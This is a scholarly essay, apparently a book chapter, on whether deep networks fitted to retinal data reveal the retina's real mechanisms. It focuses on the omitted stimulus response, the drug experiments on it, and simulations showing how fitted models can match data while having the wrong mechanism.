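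Scientists often have to reason from evidence to its best explanation, and Guest and Martin point out that this has the same logical form as the fallacy. It works only if there are good candidate explanations to choose from. How much a match should raise confidence in the network's mechanism depends on how often networks with the wrong mechanism would also match. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that the network has the retina's mechanism, and that a network with the right mechanism would match the interneurons 90 per cent of the time. If a network with the wrong mechanism would match only 5 per cent of the time, a match raises the chance to 82 per cent. If it would match 60 per cent of the time, a match raises the chance only to 27 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate for wrong mechanisms, but one could estimate it by running the same search on networks known to have the wrong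 mechanism.

Guest and Martin also complain that researchers take a match with the data as support for a model, but respond to a mismatch by adjusting the model. Something like this happened with object motion, when the network failed and the researchers changed its training data rather than its architecture. This adjustment seems fair, because they had a specific explanation for the failure that could have turned out to be wrong.

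The fourth premise has the least support. None of the comparisons involved silencing or stimulating an interneuron, and the mixed channels p and q show that a unit can follow a cell's activity closely and still have the wrong effect. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the network's accounts of retinal responses as hypotheses for future experiments, which seems right.

### Two standards for a mechanistic model

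People who agree on the evidence may still disagree about how closely a model must resemble a circuit before it explains anything. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

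By this standard, the salamander network is at best a partial explanation. The interneuron test is evidence for the first part of the mapping, at least for units with a close match. The second part is mostly missing. A weight from a first-layer unit to a second-layer unit should correspond to one cell's effect on another, but some second-layer units are probably only relays, and many units mix positive and negative weights in a way that few real cells do.

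Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept the idea of a mapping but think it can be more abstract. They argue that all neuroscientists leave out detail and that even two animals of the same species do not have identical brains. They propose two requirements. First, the model must run, meaning that it takes the same kind of input as the real system and produces the behaviour of interest for new examples. Second, researchers should map the model onto an animal using the same kind of transformation they need to map one animal's neurons onto another's.

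For higher visual areas, Cao and Yamins tentatively choose linear transformations, in which a weighted sum of one animal's neurons predicts each neuron in another. This standard would be far too lenient here, because any invertible mixture of channels would pass, including p and q with their imaginary inhibition. But they expect a stricter standard to apply in the retina, where circuits vary so little that each neuron may have a single close counterpart in another animal.

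The interneuron test comes close to this standard. It compared single units with single cells, and it set the ceiling by comparing cells from different animals, much as Cao and Yamins recommend. But a one-to-one mapping should work for the whole population, and the retina has more than 50 types of interneuron while the network has sixteen kinds of unit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reply that several anatomical types may respond in the same way, and that an earlier analysis sorted salamander amacrine cells into about eight classes by the timing of their responses. A supporter of the network could therefore say that it maps onto classes of response rather than anatomical types. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* similarly allows that people who think deep networks explain vision can admit that the explanations are incomplete.

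Cao and Yamins do not count every accurate network as a mechanistic model. One of their negative examples is a seven-layer network that accurately reproduces the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. They consider it useful for fitting data but not mechanistic, because its layers and units correspond to nothing in the cell. The salamander network is a better candidate because many of its units do resemble retinal cells.

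The two standards differ most clearly over the mixed signs. They are a fault by Kaplan and Craver's standard, because they misrepresent how the cells affect one another. Cao and Yamins list the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory neurons among the details that a model may be able to omit, depending on what it has to explain. A network might not need this distinction to explain how an intact retina responds to natural scenes. But the signs of the connections matter for explaining what happens when a drug blocks the ON bipolar cells, and the network would have to predict the result of that experiment.

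## The omitted stimulus response: a mechanism read from a network, then tested

Researchers used a fitted network to propose a mechanism for one retinal response, and another group later ran a drug experiment that bears on the proposal. Schwartz, Harris, Shrom and Berry described the response in 2007. They showed the retina a regular series of flashes and then stopped. Some ganglion cells fired a burst shortly after the first missing flash, often stronger than their response to the flashes themselves.

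The burst's timing is hard to explain because it depends on the period of the flashes. Suppose the burst comes 180 milliseconds after the last flash when the flashes are 80 milliseconds apart. When they are 160 milliseconds apart, it comes about 260 milliseconds after the last flash. In both cases, that is 100 milliseconds after the next flash was due. A plot of the burst's latency, measured from the last flash, against the period therefore has a slope of about 1. The slope would be 0 for a cell that merely responded to the end of the series, since it would fire at the same time after the last flash whatever the period. To produce a slope of 1, the circuit has to retain some trace of the period.

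### Two earlier models

Werner, Cook and Passaglia proposed in 2008 that the burst comes from two converging pathways. ON and OFF bipolar cells each filter the flashes, and the ganglion cell adds their outputs and applies a threshold. When a series of dark flashes ends, the screen stays light and the ON pathway rebounds. This model explains the burst but not why its timing changes. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, point out that the start of the model's burst shifts with the flash period but its peak does not, whereas in the retina the peak keeps time with the missing flash.

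In 2009 Gao, Schwartz, Berry and Holmes proposed a model in which the terminals of ON bipolar cells contain an oscillator. Calcium entering during the flashes tunes the oscillator to roughly the flash frequency. The voltage keeps oscillating after the last flash, so its next peak arrives at about the right time for the omitted stimulus response. Ebert (2019), in *Dynamical synapses in the retina*, rebuilt both models. The rebuilt oscillator worked only between 12 and 16 flashes per second, and its latency moved only from 175 to 177 milliseconds, a slope of about 0.1. Ebert attributes this mostly to the approximate filters used in the rebuilding, but also found that small changes to the parameters altered the output substantially. Recordings from real bipolar cells, cited by Tanaka and colleagues, are a bigger problem for the model because they showed no oscillation adapting to the flash period.

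### From 10,368 units to three pathways

Tanaka and colleagues started with one of their group's salamander networks, which was fitted to natural scenes and reproduces the omitted stimulus response. Its first layer has 10,368 units, so they needed a way to find the ones that mattered for the response.

They first divided the predicted response among the units by a method called integrated gradients. Imagine starting from a grey screen, for which the network predicts no response, and raising the contrast of the stimulus gradually to full strength. At each contrast, one computes how sensitive the response is to each unit. A unit's contribution is its filter output at full contrast multiplied by its average sensitivity along the way:

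A_c = (k_c · x) × ∫₀¹ (∂r/∂z_c) dα

Here z_c is the unit's activity before its threshold, and α is the contrast as a fraction of the full value. The contributions add up exactly to the response r, by the chain rule.

For example, let r = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), and let the two units reach 3 and 1 at full contrast, so that r = 3. The response is zero until the contrast reaches a quarter of its full value, and then has a sensitivity of 1 to each unit. The average sensitivity to each unit is therefore 0.75, so the units contribute 2.25 and 0.75, which total 3.

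These contributions differ from the drop in response caused by deleting each unit. Deleting the first unit lowers the response from 3 to 0, a loss of 3 rather than 2.25, and deleting the second lowers it from 3 to 2, a loss of 1 rather than 0.75. Attribution describes how an intact network arrives at its output, so it is at best an indirect guide to what silencing a cell would do.

A full-field flash has the same brightness everywhere, so all 1,296 copies of a filter have the same output. In the second step, Tanaka and colleagues therefore added up the contributions of the copies, which left eight numbers at each moment, one for each kind of unit. A moving bar is uniform in only one direction, so the same sum leaves 288 numbers. In the third step, they kept the kinds of unit with large contributions and built a smaller network from them, with one hidden layer and connection strengths equal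 to the average sensitivities.

The method starts from the network's own units, so its results can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, an ON unit alone computes the same function as a linear unit plus an OFF unit. If the screen darkens by 2, the ON unit contributes 0, while in the other network the linear unit contributes −2 and the OFF unit +2. The same response would be attributed to an inactive pathway in the first network and to excitation cancelling inhibition in the second. Maheswaranathan and colleagues justify the straight path from grey to full contrast partly on the ground that the result should not depend on how a network implements its function. Contributions from pixels meet this requirement because networks with the same function have the same derivatives with respect to the stimulus, but contributions from hidden units do not in general, because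 equivalent networks can have different hidden units.

### How the reduced network times the burst

Three of the eight types of unit were enough to produce the omitted stimulus response. One OFF type produced most of the small responses to the flashes, and two ON types produced the burst. One ON filter peaks early and has a long tail, so it sums over several recent flashes and responds more when they are close together. The other peaks later and decays quickly, so it responds only to the last flash, regardless of the time between flashes.

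The early ON unit contributes strongly when flashes are rapid, which makes the burst peak earlier. When flashes are slower, it contributes less, and the peak moves back towards that of the late unit. This shift does not require any part of the network to oscillate or measure the period.

This mechanism has a limited range. If each unit contributed a single bump with fixed timing, their sum would always peak between the peaks of the two bumps. To follow the flashes from 12 down to 6 per second with a slope of 1, the burst has to move by 83 milliseconds, so the bumps would have to peak at least that far apart and still be wide enough to merge. In the network, the early unit's contribution can also change shape as it sums over different flashes, which may extend the range. Tanaka and colleagues show that the reduced network's peak shifts with frequency. In the full networks, Maheswaranathan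 and colleagues found that slopes across a population of model ganglion cells were centred near 1.

Tanaka and colleagues also applied their method to three responses that physiologists had already explained: latency coding, motion reversal and motion anticipation. Each reduced network resembled an existing explanation. This is encouraging, but latency coding, in which a stronger flash brings an earlier response, gives reason for some caution. The reduced network had a fast OFF pathway that excites the ganglion cell and a slower ON pathway that cuts the excitation short, more so for stronger flashes. They considered this consistent with all the existing experiments. Four years later, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the ON and OFF pathways in their networks each showed latency coding, because inhibition within each pathway grew with contrast. They noted that this fitted the earlier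 experiments better, since the OFF pathway still shows latency coding when a drug blocks the ON pathway.

### One OFF and two ON, or two OFF and one ON

The account of the omitted stimulus response also changed. Maheswaranathan, Tanaka and colleagues reported two types of OFF unit and one type of ON unit with a biphasic filter, which changes sign over time. The ON type and one of the OFF types produced the burst, and the ratio of their contributions set its timing. A network with only these three pathways, each with its own filter and threshold, reproduced the main features of the response. The networks fitted to white noise, which largely lack the burst, had no biphasic ON unit.

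Both accounts have three pathways, and in both the burst's timing depends on the balance between two signals with different time courses. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this relation by averaging over three networks, so it doesn't seem to be peculiar to one fit. But one of the two pathways that produce the burst changed from ON to OFF between the two accounts.

The change may come partly from how units were labelled. Tanaka and colleagues classified a unit by its overall effect, multiplying its filter by the sign of its influence on the ganglion cell. A unit with an OFF filter and a negative influence therefore counted as ON, because brightening reduces its activity and so raises the ganglion cell's firing. In their analysis of latency coding, Maheswaranathan and colleagues classified units by the filter alone, which would make the same unit OFF. They don't say whether this explains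 the difference, and the two analyses may have used networks with different units.

Whether a pathway begins with ON or OFF bipolar cells affects what a drug experiment should find. Both papers cite drug studies suggesting that the response requires ON bipolar cells. If both burst-producing pathways begin with ON bipolar cells, a drug that blocks those cells should abolish the burst. If one begins with OFF bipolar cells, that pathway would still work under the drug, and the burst would disappear only if the pathway could not bring the ganglion cell to threshold by itself. Tanaka and colleagues had left open whether different starting weights, architectures and recordings would produce the same reduced network. These two papers suggest that the general principle is more stable than the identity of the pathways.

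### Blocking glycine in the mouse retina

Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) examined the timing in the mouse retina in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*. They showed series of 12 dark flashes, each lasting 40 milliseconds, at five frequencies from 6 to 16 per second. After the series ended, 143 ON ganglion cells responded. The researchers counted this as an omitted stimulus response only if the slope was at least 0.7, as it was in 40 cells.

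They then added strychnine, which blocks transmission by the amacrine cells that use glycine. In 12 cells that had shown the shift, the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07. The period grows by 104 milliseconds from the fastest flashes to the slowest, so the burst moved by about 118 milliseconds without the drug and about 7 milliseconds with it. The drug hardly changed the timing after the fastest flashes, but it made the burst come much earlier after slow ones. The cells still responded to the end of the series, but the timing of their response no longer tracked the missing flash. The cells varied a good deal (a standard error of 0.18 across 12 cells implies a standard deviation of about 0.6), but the fall in the average is too large to dismiss.

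Ebert and colleagues also checked whether the shift could come from the duration or average brightness of the flash series rather than its rhythm, since a series of slow flashes lasts longer and is brighter on average than a series of fast ones. Steady dark periods with the same durations, or the same average brightness, produced bursts with almost constant latency. Brightening the gaps between flashes to keep the average brightness the same at every frequency left most of the shift intact, with a slope of 0.74 compared with 0.89 for the ordinary flashes. But when each flash lasted for half the period, the slope fell to −0.13. The cells still fired a burst, but its timing no longer followed the rhythm, as it would have if the mechanism simply measured the time between flashes.

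### A synapse that weakens with use

To explain these results, Ebert and colleagues built a small circuit model in which a ganglion cell receives three inputs. The ON pathway provides excitation and slightly slower inhibition, which both fall during dark flashes. When the flashes end, the excitation recovers first and is briefly stronger than the inhibition, so the cell fires a burst. The third input is inhibition from an OFF amacrine cell that releases glycine. Dark flashes activate this amacrine cell, and its inhibition outlasts them, which delays the burst.

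The length of the delay depends on how strong this inhibition is. In the model, the amacrine cell's synapse is depressing, which means that it weakens with use as it runs short of transmitter. Let n be the fraction of transmitter available. It recovers at a rate k and runs down at a rate d that depends on the amacrine cell's activity:

dn/dt = k(1 − n) − dn

If d stays constant, n settles at k/(k + d). Ebert and colleagues set k to 10 per second, so a d of about 4.3 per second gives n = 0.7 and a d of 1.1 per second gives n = 0.9. These values roughly match the model's behaviour, in which fast flashes weaken the inhibition by about 30 per cent and slow ones by about 10 per cent. Because the inhibition is weaker after fast flashes, the burst comes sooner than it does after slow ones.

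The model also suggests why the shift disappears when each flash lasts half the period. Flashes of 40 milliseconds fill 24 per cent of the time at 6 per second and 64 per cent at 16 per second, so the synapse weakens more at the higher frequency. Flashes that last half the period fill 50 per cent of the time at every frequency, so the synapse should weaken by about the same amount and the delay should stay roughly constant. Ebert and colleagues' simulations reproduced the loss of the shift.

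When they removed the amacrine cell from the model to imitate strychnine, the slope fell from 1.13 to 0.30. They also had to weaken the ON inhibition, because otherwise the model responded to every flash, unlike the real cells. They consider this weakening realistic, since strychnine should also block any ON amacrine cells that use glycine. In a separate simulation, they kept the amacrine cell but held n at 1 so that its synapse no longer weakened, and the slope was 0.31. In this model, inhibition of constant strength delays the burst without making it follow the period.

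With n fixed, the circuit is just an LN model. As long as the three pathways respond linearly to the flashes, the ganglion cell's response is

r = φ(w_E k_E · x + w_I k_I · x + n w_A k_A · x) = φ((w_E k_E + w_I k_I + n w_A k_A) · x)

where the subscripts stand for the ON excitation, the ON inhibition and the amacrine cell. The sum in the inner brackets is a single filter. Someone who fitted an LN model to this circuit could predict it perfectly and find no sign of an amacrine cell. If n depends on the recent stimulus, the amacrine cell's term becomes a product of two quantities that both vary with the stimulus, and no single filter can replace it. The existing dual-pathway model resembles the version with fixed n, which explains why it produces a burst but not the correct shift.

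### Five flashes against twelve

The synapse weakens gradually, so a short series of flashes should leave it further from its steady state. Ebert and colleagues' model predicted a smaller burst after five flashes than after twelve, and a slope of 0.63 instead of 1.13. When they then ran the experiment, the bursts were smaller after five flashes at every frequency except the lowest, and the slope fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

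The slope fell, as the model had predicted, but by only 0.15 instead of 0.5. The experiment used a single mouse, and after correction for multiple tests the change in latency was not significant at any one frequency. The change in the burst's size was clearer, with p = 0.001 at 10 flashes per second and a much smaller p-value at 16. Ebert and colleagues chose the synapse's parameters by hand to produce the slope of about 1 for twelve flashes, so that slope was not a prediction. The five-flash result is a better test of the model, though the prediction was only moderately successful.

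We can also infer, without running it, that a network like the salamander one must predict the same burst after five flashes as after twelve in this experiment, with the same size, latency and slope, at the times when these cells fire. Its first-layer filters cover the last 400 milliseconds, and its later layers have no memory. Counting back from the last flash, the two series are identical until the sixth-last flash, where the shorter series has only grey. That flash ends five periods before the end of the last one. At 12 flashes per second or fewer, five periods are more than 400 milliseconds, so the network receives the same input in both cases once the last flash has ended. At 16 per second, five periods are 312 milliseconds, so the inputs become identical 88 milliseconds after the last flash. In the mouse recordings, the burst at this frequency came later than that, between 142 and 483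 milliseconds after the last flash.

The smaller bursts after five flashes contradict this, so a network with such a short memory cannot fully describe these mouse cells. It also could not produce the latest bursts, because its whole input is grey 400 milliseconds after the last flash. These failures count against the length of the filters, and might be fixed by longer filters or by the slow synaptic dynamics that Maheswaranathan and colleagues have begun to add. The smaller bursts don't single out inhibition as the cause, since any slow adaptation in the retina could make the response depend on the number of flashes.

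### Was the network misleading?

Virgili and Marre use this case as their example of the degeneracy problem. They say that Tanaka and colleagues used a network to suggest that the response comes from several types of bipolar cell with different timing, but that later work showed the key component is an amacrine cell with depressing synapses. They conclude that mechanistic insights from a deep network can be misleading even when the network reproduces the phenomenon. Marre is also an author of the mouse study.

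Tanaka and colleagues described their result as a hypothesis about three bipolar cell pathways, and the mouse experiment suggests that the timing depends on amacrine cells. The network's synapses have fixed strengths, so it could not represent a depressing synapse directly and could only approximate the effect with its filters and thresholds.

However, the network's data came mostly from OFF ganglion cells in salamanders, while Ebert and colleagues studied ON cells in mice and say their model does not explain the similar response in OFF cells. In the salamander, Schwartz and Berry had found in 2008 that blocking inhibition from amacrine cells had little effect on the burst. Ebert and colleagues reply that Schwartz and Berry checked only whether the burst was present, not whether its latency still followed the period. The objection is fair, since strychnine left the burst in place in the mouse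 too, but it means the salamander experiment doesn't settle the matter.

The evidence for a depressing synapse is less direct than the evidence for glycine. Strychnine acts on the whole retina and probably raises the background activity of many cells. Ebert and colleagues argue that this should shorten the latency at all frequencies without changing the slope, which is plausible, but they did not include these side effects in their model. They acknowledge that no method exists for stopping a synapse from weakening without also changing its strength, so their case for depression depends on the model. A simpler model, with depression in the terminals of bipolar cells, could also produce the shift, but they rejected it because it did not fit their results with altered brightness or readily explain the effect of strychnine. When they blocked GABA, the other main inhibitory transmitter, some cells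 lost the shift and others lost the whole burst, and the effects varied too much between experiments for a firm conclusion. They also could not tell from the drug experiments which types of amacrine cell are involved. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* (Calbiague‐Garcia, Varro and colleagues, 2025), a review of amacrine cells that Marre co-wrote, notes that the roles and connections of most types remain poorly understood.

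The circuit model also has some degeneracy. It has 19 parameters, several of which Ebert and colleagues chose by hand, and its ON inhibition represents both horizontal cells and several kinds of amacrine cell. They expect that more detailed circuits might make similar predictions. The circuit model deserves more trust than the network on this question mainly because they checked it against an experiment that altered the retinal circuit.

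Ebert and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two accounts: the network's units may represent a mixture of bipolar and amacrine properties. This would not be surprising, because several recorded amacrine cells had correlated well with units in the network's first layer. They object that Tanaka and colleagues' mechanism is purely excitatory, but the attribution method can't really establish that. Maheswaranathan and colleagues define excitation as any positive contribution to the firing rate, whatever the circuitry in between, so a unit that represents an inhibitory cell falling silent would count as excitatory.

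In both mechanisms, the flash frequency changes the balance between influences with different time courses, and this balance sets the time of the peak. The network changes the balance with a filter that sums over several flashes, and the circuit model with a synapse that weakens. The network's explanation may therefore be right that the timing depends on such a balance but wrong about which cells provide it. That error would still be serious for a physiologist, who has to decide which cells to block.

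Tanaka and colleagues presented their account of the omitted stimulus response as a new hypothesis for experiments to test, and readers who treated it that way would not be misled if it failed. But they also concluded that their results confirmed that deep networks learn computational mechanisms similar to those of the retina. Virgili and Marre's criticism applies much better to this broader conclusion. The network's agreement with earlier explanations of other responses did not make its new account of this response reliable at the level of cells.

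Repeating the strychnine test in the salamander could settle more of the dispute. The experiment would record from the kinds of ganglion cell that the network was built to predict, using flashes at several frequencies, and measure the peak of the burst. If the slope stayed near 1, the mouse result would not count against the network's account of the salamander, and the two species might use different circuits. If the slope fell to near 0, the bipolar interpretation would be wrong for the salamander, which it was meant to describe.

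## Fitting models to circuits whose mechanism is known

Simulations can help show how often a network with the wrong mechanism would match a circuit. Researchers generate artificial recordings from a model circuit (the teacher), fit a second model (the student) to those recordings, and compare the internal mechanisms of the two. They can't make this comparison with recordings from an animal, because nobody knows the animal's full mechanism. Genkin and Engel used this method with simulated spikes and found that the best predictors could have spurious features.

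Failures in these teacher-student tests are usually more informative than successes. A simulated circuit is simpler than nervous tissue, and researchers can remove the noise, record for as long as they like and make sure the student can copy the teacher. A method that fails under these conditions will probably fail on an animal too, but one that succeeds may not work on an animal.

### One rhythm, many circuits

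Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in crabs and lobsters, and showed that many different configurations can lead to the same behaviour, as Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) note in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. A model fitted only to the rhythm of one of these circuits could therefore reproduce it perfectly with different cells and synapses. Individual animals might differ in the same way, in which case the degeneracy would be biological as well as a property of the model.

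Averaging several successful student models would not necessarily help. Suppose the rhythm is right whenever the strength of a synapse multiplied by the duration of its effect equals 6. A strength of 1 with a duration of 6 works, and so does a strength of 6 with a duration of 1. But averaging the two gives a strength of 3.5 and a duration of 3.5, whose product is 12.25 instead of 6.

### Choosing between architectures

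Han and colleagues tested whether common similarity scores can identify the kind of network that produced a set of responses. They started with real recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Networks with very different designs predicted these recordings almost equally well. In three of the four visual areas, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was between 0.016 and 0.023. In the fourth, the primary visual cortex, networks with built-in features of that area did clearly better. Either the other designs are about equally good models of the cortex, or the scores cannot distinguish between them.

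The researchers replaced the cortex with an image-recognition network, called the teacher. Six networks took this role in turn: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S, and two designs (a transformer and a "mixer") that combine information across the image in other ways. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the teacher as it processed 3,200 images. The candidate models always included one with the teacher's architecture, usually trained from a different seed, and the teacher's responses had no noise.

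One score is the correlation between each of the teacher's units and its prediction from a weighted sum of a candidate's units. The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet18 and of the recurrent network CORnet-S. CORnet-S could be the best match for ResNet18, which would lead an investigator to infer recurrent connections in a network that has none. This mistake matters because Kar and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the visual cortex uses recurrent connections, citing as part of their evidence that recurrent networks predict it better.

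The other score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole populations of units:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The rows of X and Y are images, the columns are the candidate's and the teacher's units, respectively, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the main test, the right architecture for the teachers had the highest CKA score, but some wrong ones came close. Rotating the whole set of units also leaves CKA unchanged, so even a perfect score would not show which unit corresponds to which cell.

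Han and colleagues measured how well a score separates right from wrong with an index:

(score of right architecture − average score of wrong ones) / (score of right architecture + average score of wrong ones)

If the right architecture scored 0.80 and the others averaged 0.72, the index would be only 0.05. Identification depended strongly on the choice of images, which has nothing to do with the teacher's architecture. These results are a good reason to distrust claims about a circuit's design that rest on small differences in score, but they don't give an error rate for the salamander comparison, which matched single units to single cells.

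### How unrecorded neurons distort connections

A recording usually covers a small fraction of a circuit. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017) worked out the consequences in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*. When neuron 1 fires, it may affect neuron 2 both directly and through neurons that nobody recorded. The measured effect, called the effective interaction, is approximately the direct connection plus a contribution from every path through the hidden neurons. Each contribution is the product of the connections along the path and the sensitivities of the hidden neurons on it.

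Their first example has three neurons. Neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2. Neuron 3 also becomes less responsive after it fires, which the model represents as inhibition of itself. If only neurons 1 and 2 are in the recording, the effective interaction is

J₂₁ + J₂₃J₃₁ / (1 − J₃₃)

where J₂₁ is the strength of the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2, and so on. This version leaves out timing and sets the sensitivity of each hidden neuron to 1. Suppose J₂₁ = 3, J₃₁ = 1, J₂₃ = −2 and J₃₃ = −1. The path through neuron 3 contributes −2/2 = −1, so the effective interaction is 2.

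The second example removes neuron 3's inhibition of itself and adds a fourth neuron, which neuron 1 excites and which inhibits neuron 3. With the other strengths unchanged, the path through neuron 3 alone now contributes −2. If J₄₁ = 1 and J₃₄ = −0.5, the path through neurons 4 and 3 contributes 1 × (−0.5) × (−2) = 1. The effective interaction is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, as before, although a separate neuron now limits neuron 3's activity. Removing neuron 4, which the first circuit lacks, would lower the effective interaction to 1.

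Brinkman and colleagues also matched the timing by adjusting the connection strengths, so that both circuits had nearly the same effective interaction, with brief excitation followed by inhibition. They suggest that enough data might reveal the small remaining differences, but the amount needed could be impractically large.

Larger circuits have the same problem. In a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, three of which were recorded, the effective interaction for one purely excitatory connection started as excitation and turned into inhibition. Only about a fifth of the possible connections existed, yet effective interactions also appeared between neurons with no direct connection.

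The effect of hidden neurons on the measured interactions depends on how connection strengths scale with the size of the network. If strengths shrink in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, the effect is almost zero. If they shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, as experiments in cultured tissue suggest, the errors can reach about half the typical strength of a true connection. Brinkman and colleagues showed that, in certain random networks, the main part of the error is proportional to √(1 − f), where f is the fraction of neurons recorded. Recording half the neurons would therefore reduce this part of the error by only 29 per cent.

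### Unrecorded neurons and false memory

Unrecorded neurons can also make a circuit seem to store information differently from the way it actually does. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They built two teachers that add up an input over time and remember the total.

The first teacher is a line attractor, in which one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its natural decay, so the activity stays wherever the input leaves it along a line. The second is a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes the signal to the next and the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end. A disturbance along the line would persist in the first network, but the chain would eventually lose it.

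For each teacher, the researchers fitted a linear student model with five hidden dimensions to recordings of 5 per cent of the neurons. Both students reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to be line attractors, because the slowest pattern of activity in each decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next slowest. The first teacher was a line attractor, but the chain has no such slow pattern.

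A chain of three neurons shows where the false memory comes from:

τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + noise
τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ + z₁ + noise
τ dz₃/dt = −z₃ + z₂ + noise

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the neurons' activities, and each neuron receives independent noise of equal strength. None of them excites itself, so each one's own activity decays with time constant τ. Suppose an investigator records only neuron 3 and fits

τ dx/dt = −x + ax + noise

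where a is the neuron's excitation of itself. For a long recording and no penalty on a, Qian and colleagues' general formula gives a = cov(z₂, z₃) / var(z₃). Neuron 2 is missing from the data, so the fit uses the part of its signal that neuron 3's own activity can predict. If z₁ has a variance of 1, z₃ has a variance of 1.875 and its covariance with z₂ is 0.875. Then a = 0.47, and the student's time constant is τ/(1 − a), or about 1.9τ. At the end of a chain of 100 neurons, the same calculation gives about 11τ. Qian and colleagues proved that when the number of recorded neurons is fixed, the student approaches a line attractor as the chain gets longer.

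They found the same kind of error in some networks whose activity is confined to a few dimensions. In nonlinear teachers, it could produce false stable states or self-sustaining oscillations. Adding spare units to the student to represent the missing neurons did not remove the problem. But when a noise-driven teacher had symmetric connections, a student with access to 5 per cent of the neurons did not show a false line attractor, and it recovered a real one when the teacher had it. Finding a line attractor in a fitted model is weak evidence that the circuit has one, because a long chain can produce the same result.

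More complete recordings should help. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an idealised case in which the investigator knows the equations and the weights of every recorded neuron. Even then, reconstructions of the hidden dynamics can differ greatly from the truth if the sample of recorded neurons is extremely small.

### Automated search in a simulated zebrafish

Recording every neuron removes this difficulty but does not guarantee that the fitted model has the right mechanism. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, with a simulated larval zebrafish as the teacher. It has a body, swims in water and responds to moving stripes much as real larvae do. Its retina sends signals to 8 units in the early pretectum (a visual area), which drive 24 units in the late pretectum. These drive 4 units that control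 swimming and turning.

The student had access to the activity of all 36 units, the signal from the retina, and whether the fish was swimming. The researchers showed each eye stripes moving inward or outward, which gives four combinations. They fitted models to three combinations and used the fourth to test whether the models worked in new conditions.

With the retinal signal removed, the teacher's own equations predicted worse than a simple baseline that assumed the activity would stay the same. Suppose a unit keeps 90 per cent of its activity at each step and receives an input of 0.1, so that its activity stays at 1. Without the input, the correct equation predicts 0.9, then 0.81, and about 0.35 after ten steps, while the baseline correctly predicts 1 at every step. Someone who ranked models by prediction error alone would reject the true circuit. With the retinal signal restored, the teacher's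 equations were accurate to the limits of computer arithmetic.

The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write and revise programs that predicted the next activity of every unit. An automated search kept building on the programs with the lowest errors. The best program's average error was almost ten times smaller than that of the standard forecasting methods, but it had the wrong mechanism. A second search, which gave the language model hints about the wiring, did much better:

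| Error of the best program | Without wiring hints | With wiring hints |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predictions for the new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Effects of units on one another | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Activity ranges from 0 to 1, so an average error of 0.14 on the new stimulus is large. The researchers also calculated how a small change in each unit altered the others, and compared the results with the teacher's. In the teacher, late pretectal units depend on the early pretectum and have no connections among themselves. The program without hints largely missed the inputs from the early pretectum and had the late units influence one another instead.

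This substitution probably worked because the signals change slowly. At each time step, an early pretectal unit moves only 1 per cent of the way towards its new level when the fish is resting, and 0.2 per cent when it is swimming. The late units' previous activity therefore predicts their current activity well, even though it does not cause it. The program had the correct input available, but using it would have improved predictions little for the familiar stimuli.

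Choosing the most accurate program from the search without hints increased the error on the new stimulus. That program's error was 0.14, while the median among the 50 best-scoring programs was 0.008. But none of the 50 is likely to have had the right mechanism, because their median error in the effects between units was 7.58, nearly as high as the most accurate program's.

With the hints, which gave only the presence or absence of each connection, the search recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and their relative strengths. Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that a wiring diagram may be enough to let a fit find the mechanism. But the hints also included two facts that a map of synapses would not directly show: late pretectal units do not depend on their own past activity, and swimming changes how early pretectal units update. The test also had complete recordings and little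 or no noise, and the researchers leave harder conditions to future work.

### Recovering a neuron's hidden states

A student model can also contain accurate information about a hidden variable without learning the right law for how that variable changes. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) found this in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, using a single simulated neuron as the teacher.

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the spikes of a squid's giant nerve fibre with three hidden variables, n, m and h. These "gates" have values between 0 and 1 and control the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane. Each gate moves towards a level that depends on the voltage V, for example

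dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ_m(V)

where m∞ is the level that m approaches and τ_m is the time it takes. The m gate is the fast one.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings. Some used current clamp, in which the experimenter injects a current and measures the voltage, and others used voltage clamp, in which the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. The student received only the currents and voltages, not the gates' values, number or equations. It had between one and six hidden states and was designed so that each state moves towards a voltage-dependent level, as the real gates do.

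The student had to predict the next 20 milliseconds from 15 milliseconds of data. With one hidden state, its typical error was 63 per cent of the standard deviation of the response. With three it was 45 per cent, and five random seeds gave almost identical errors. This is a good sign, since the teacher has three gates, but the error was still large. In voltage clamp it was only about 15 per cent.

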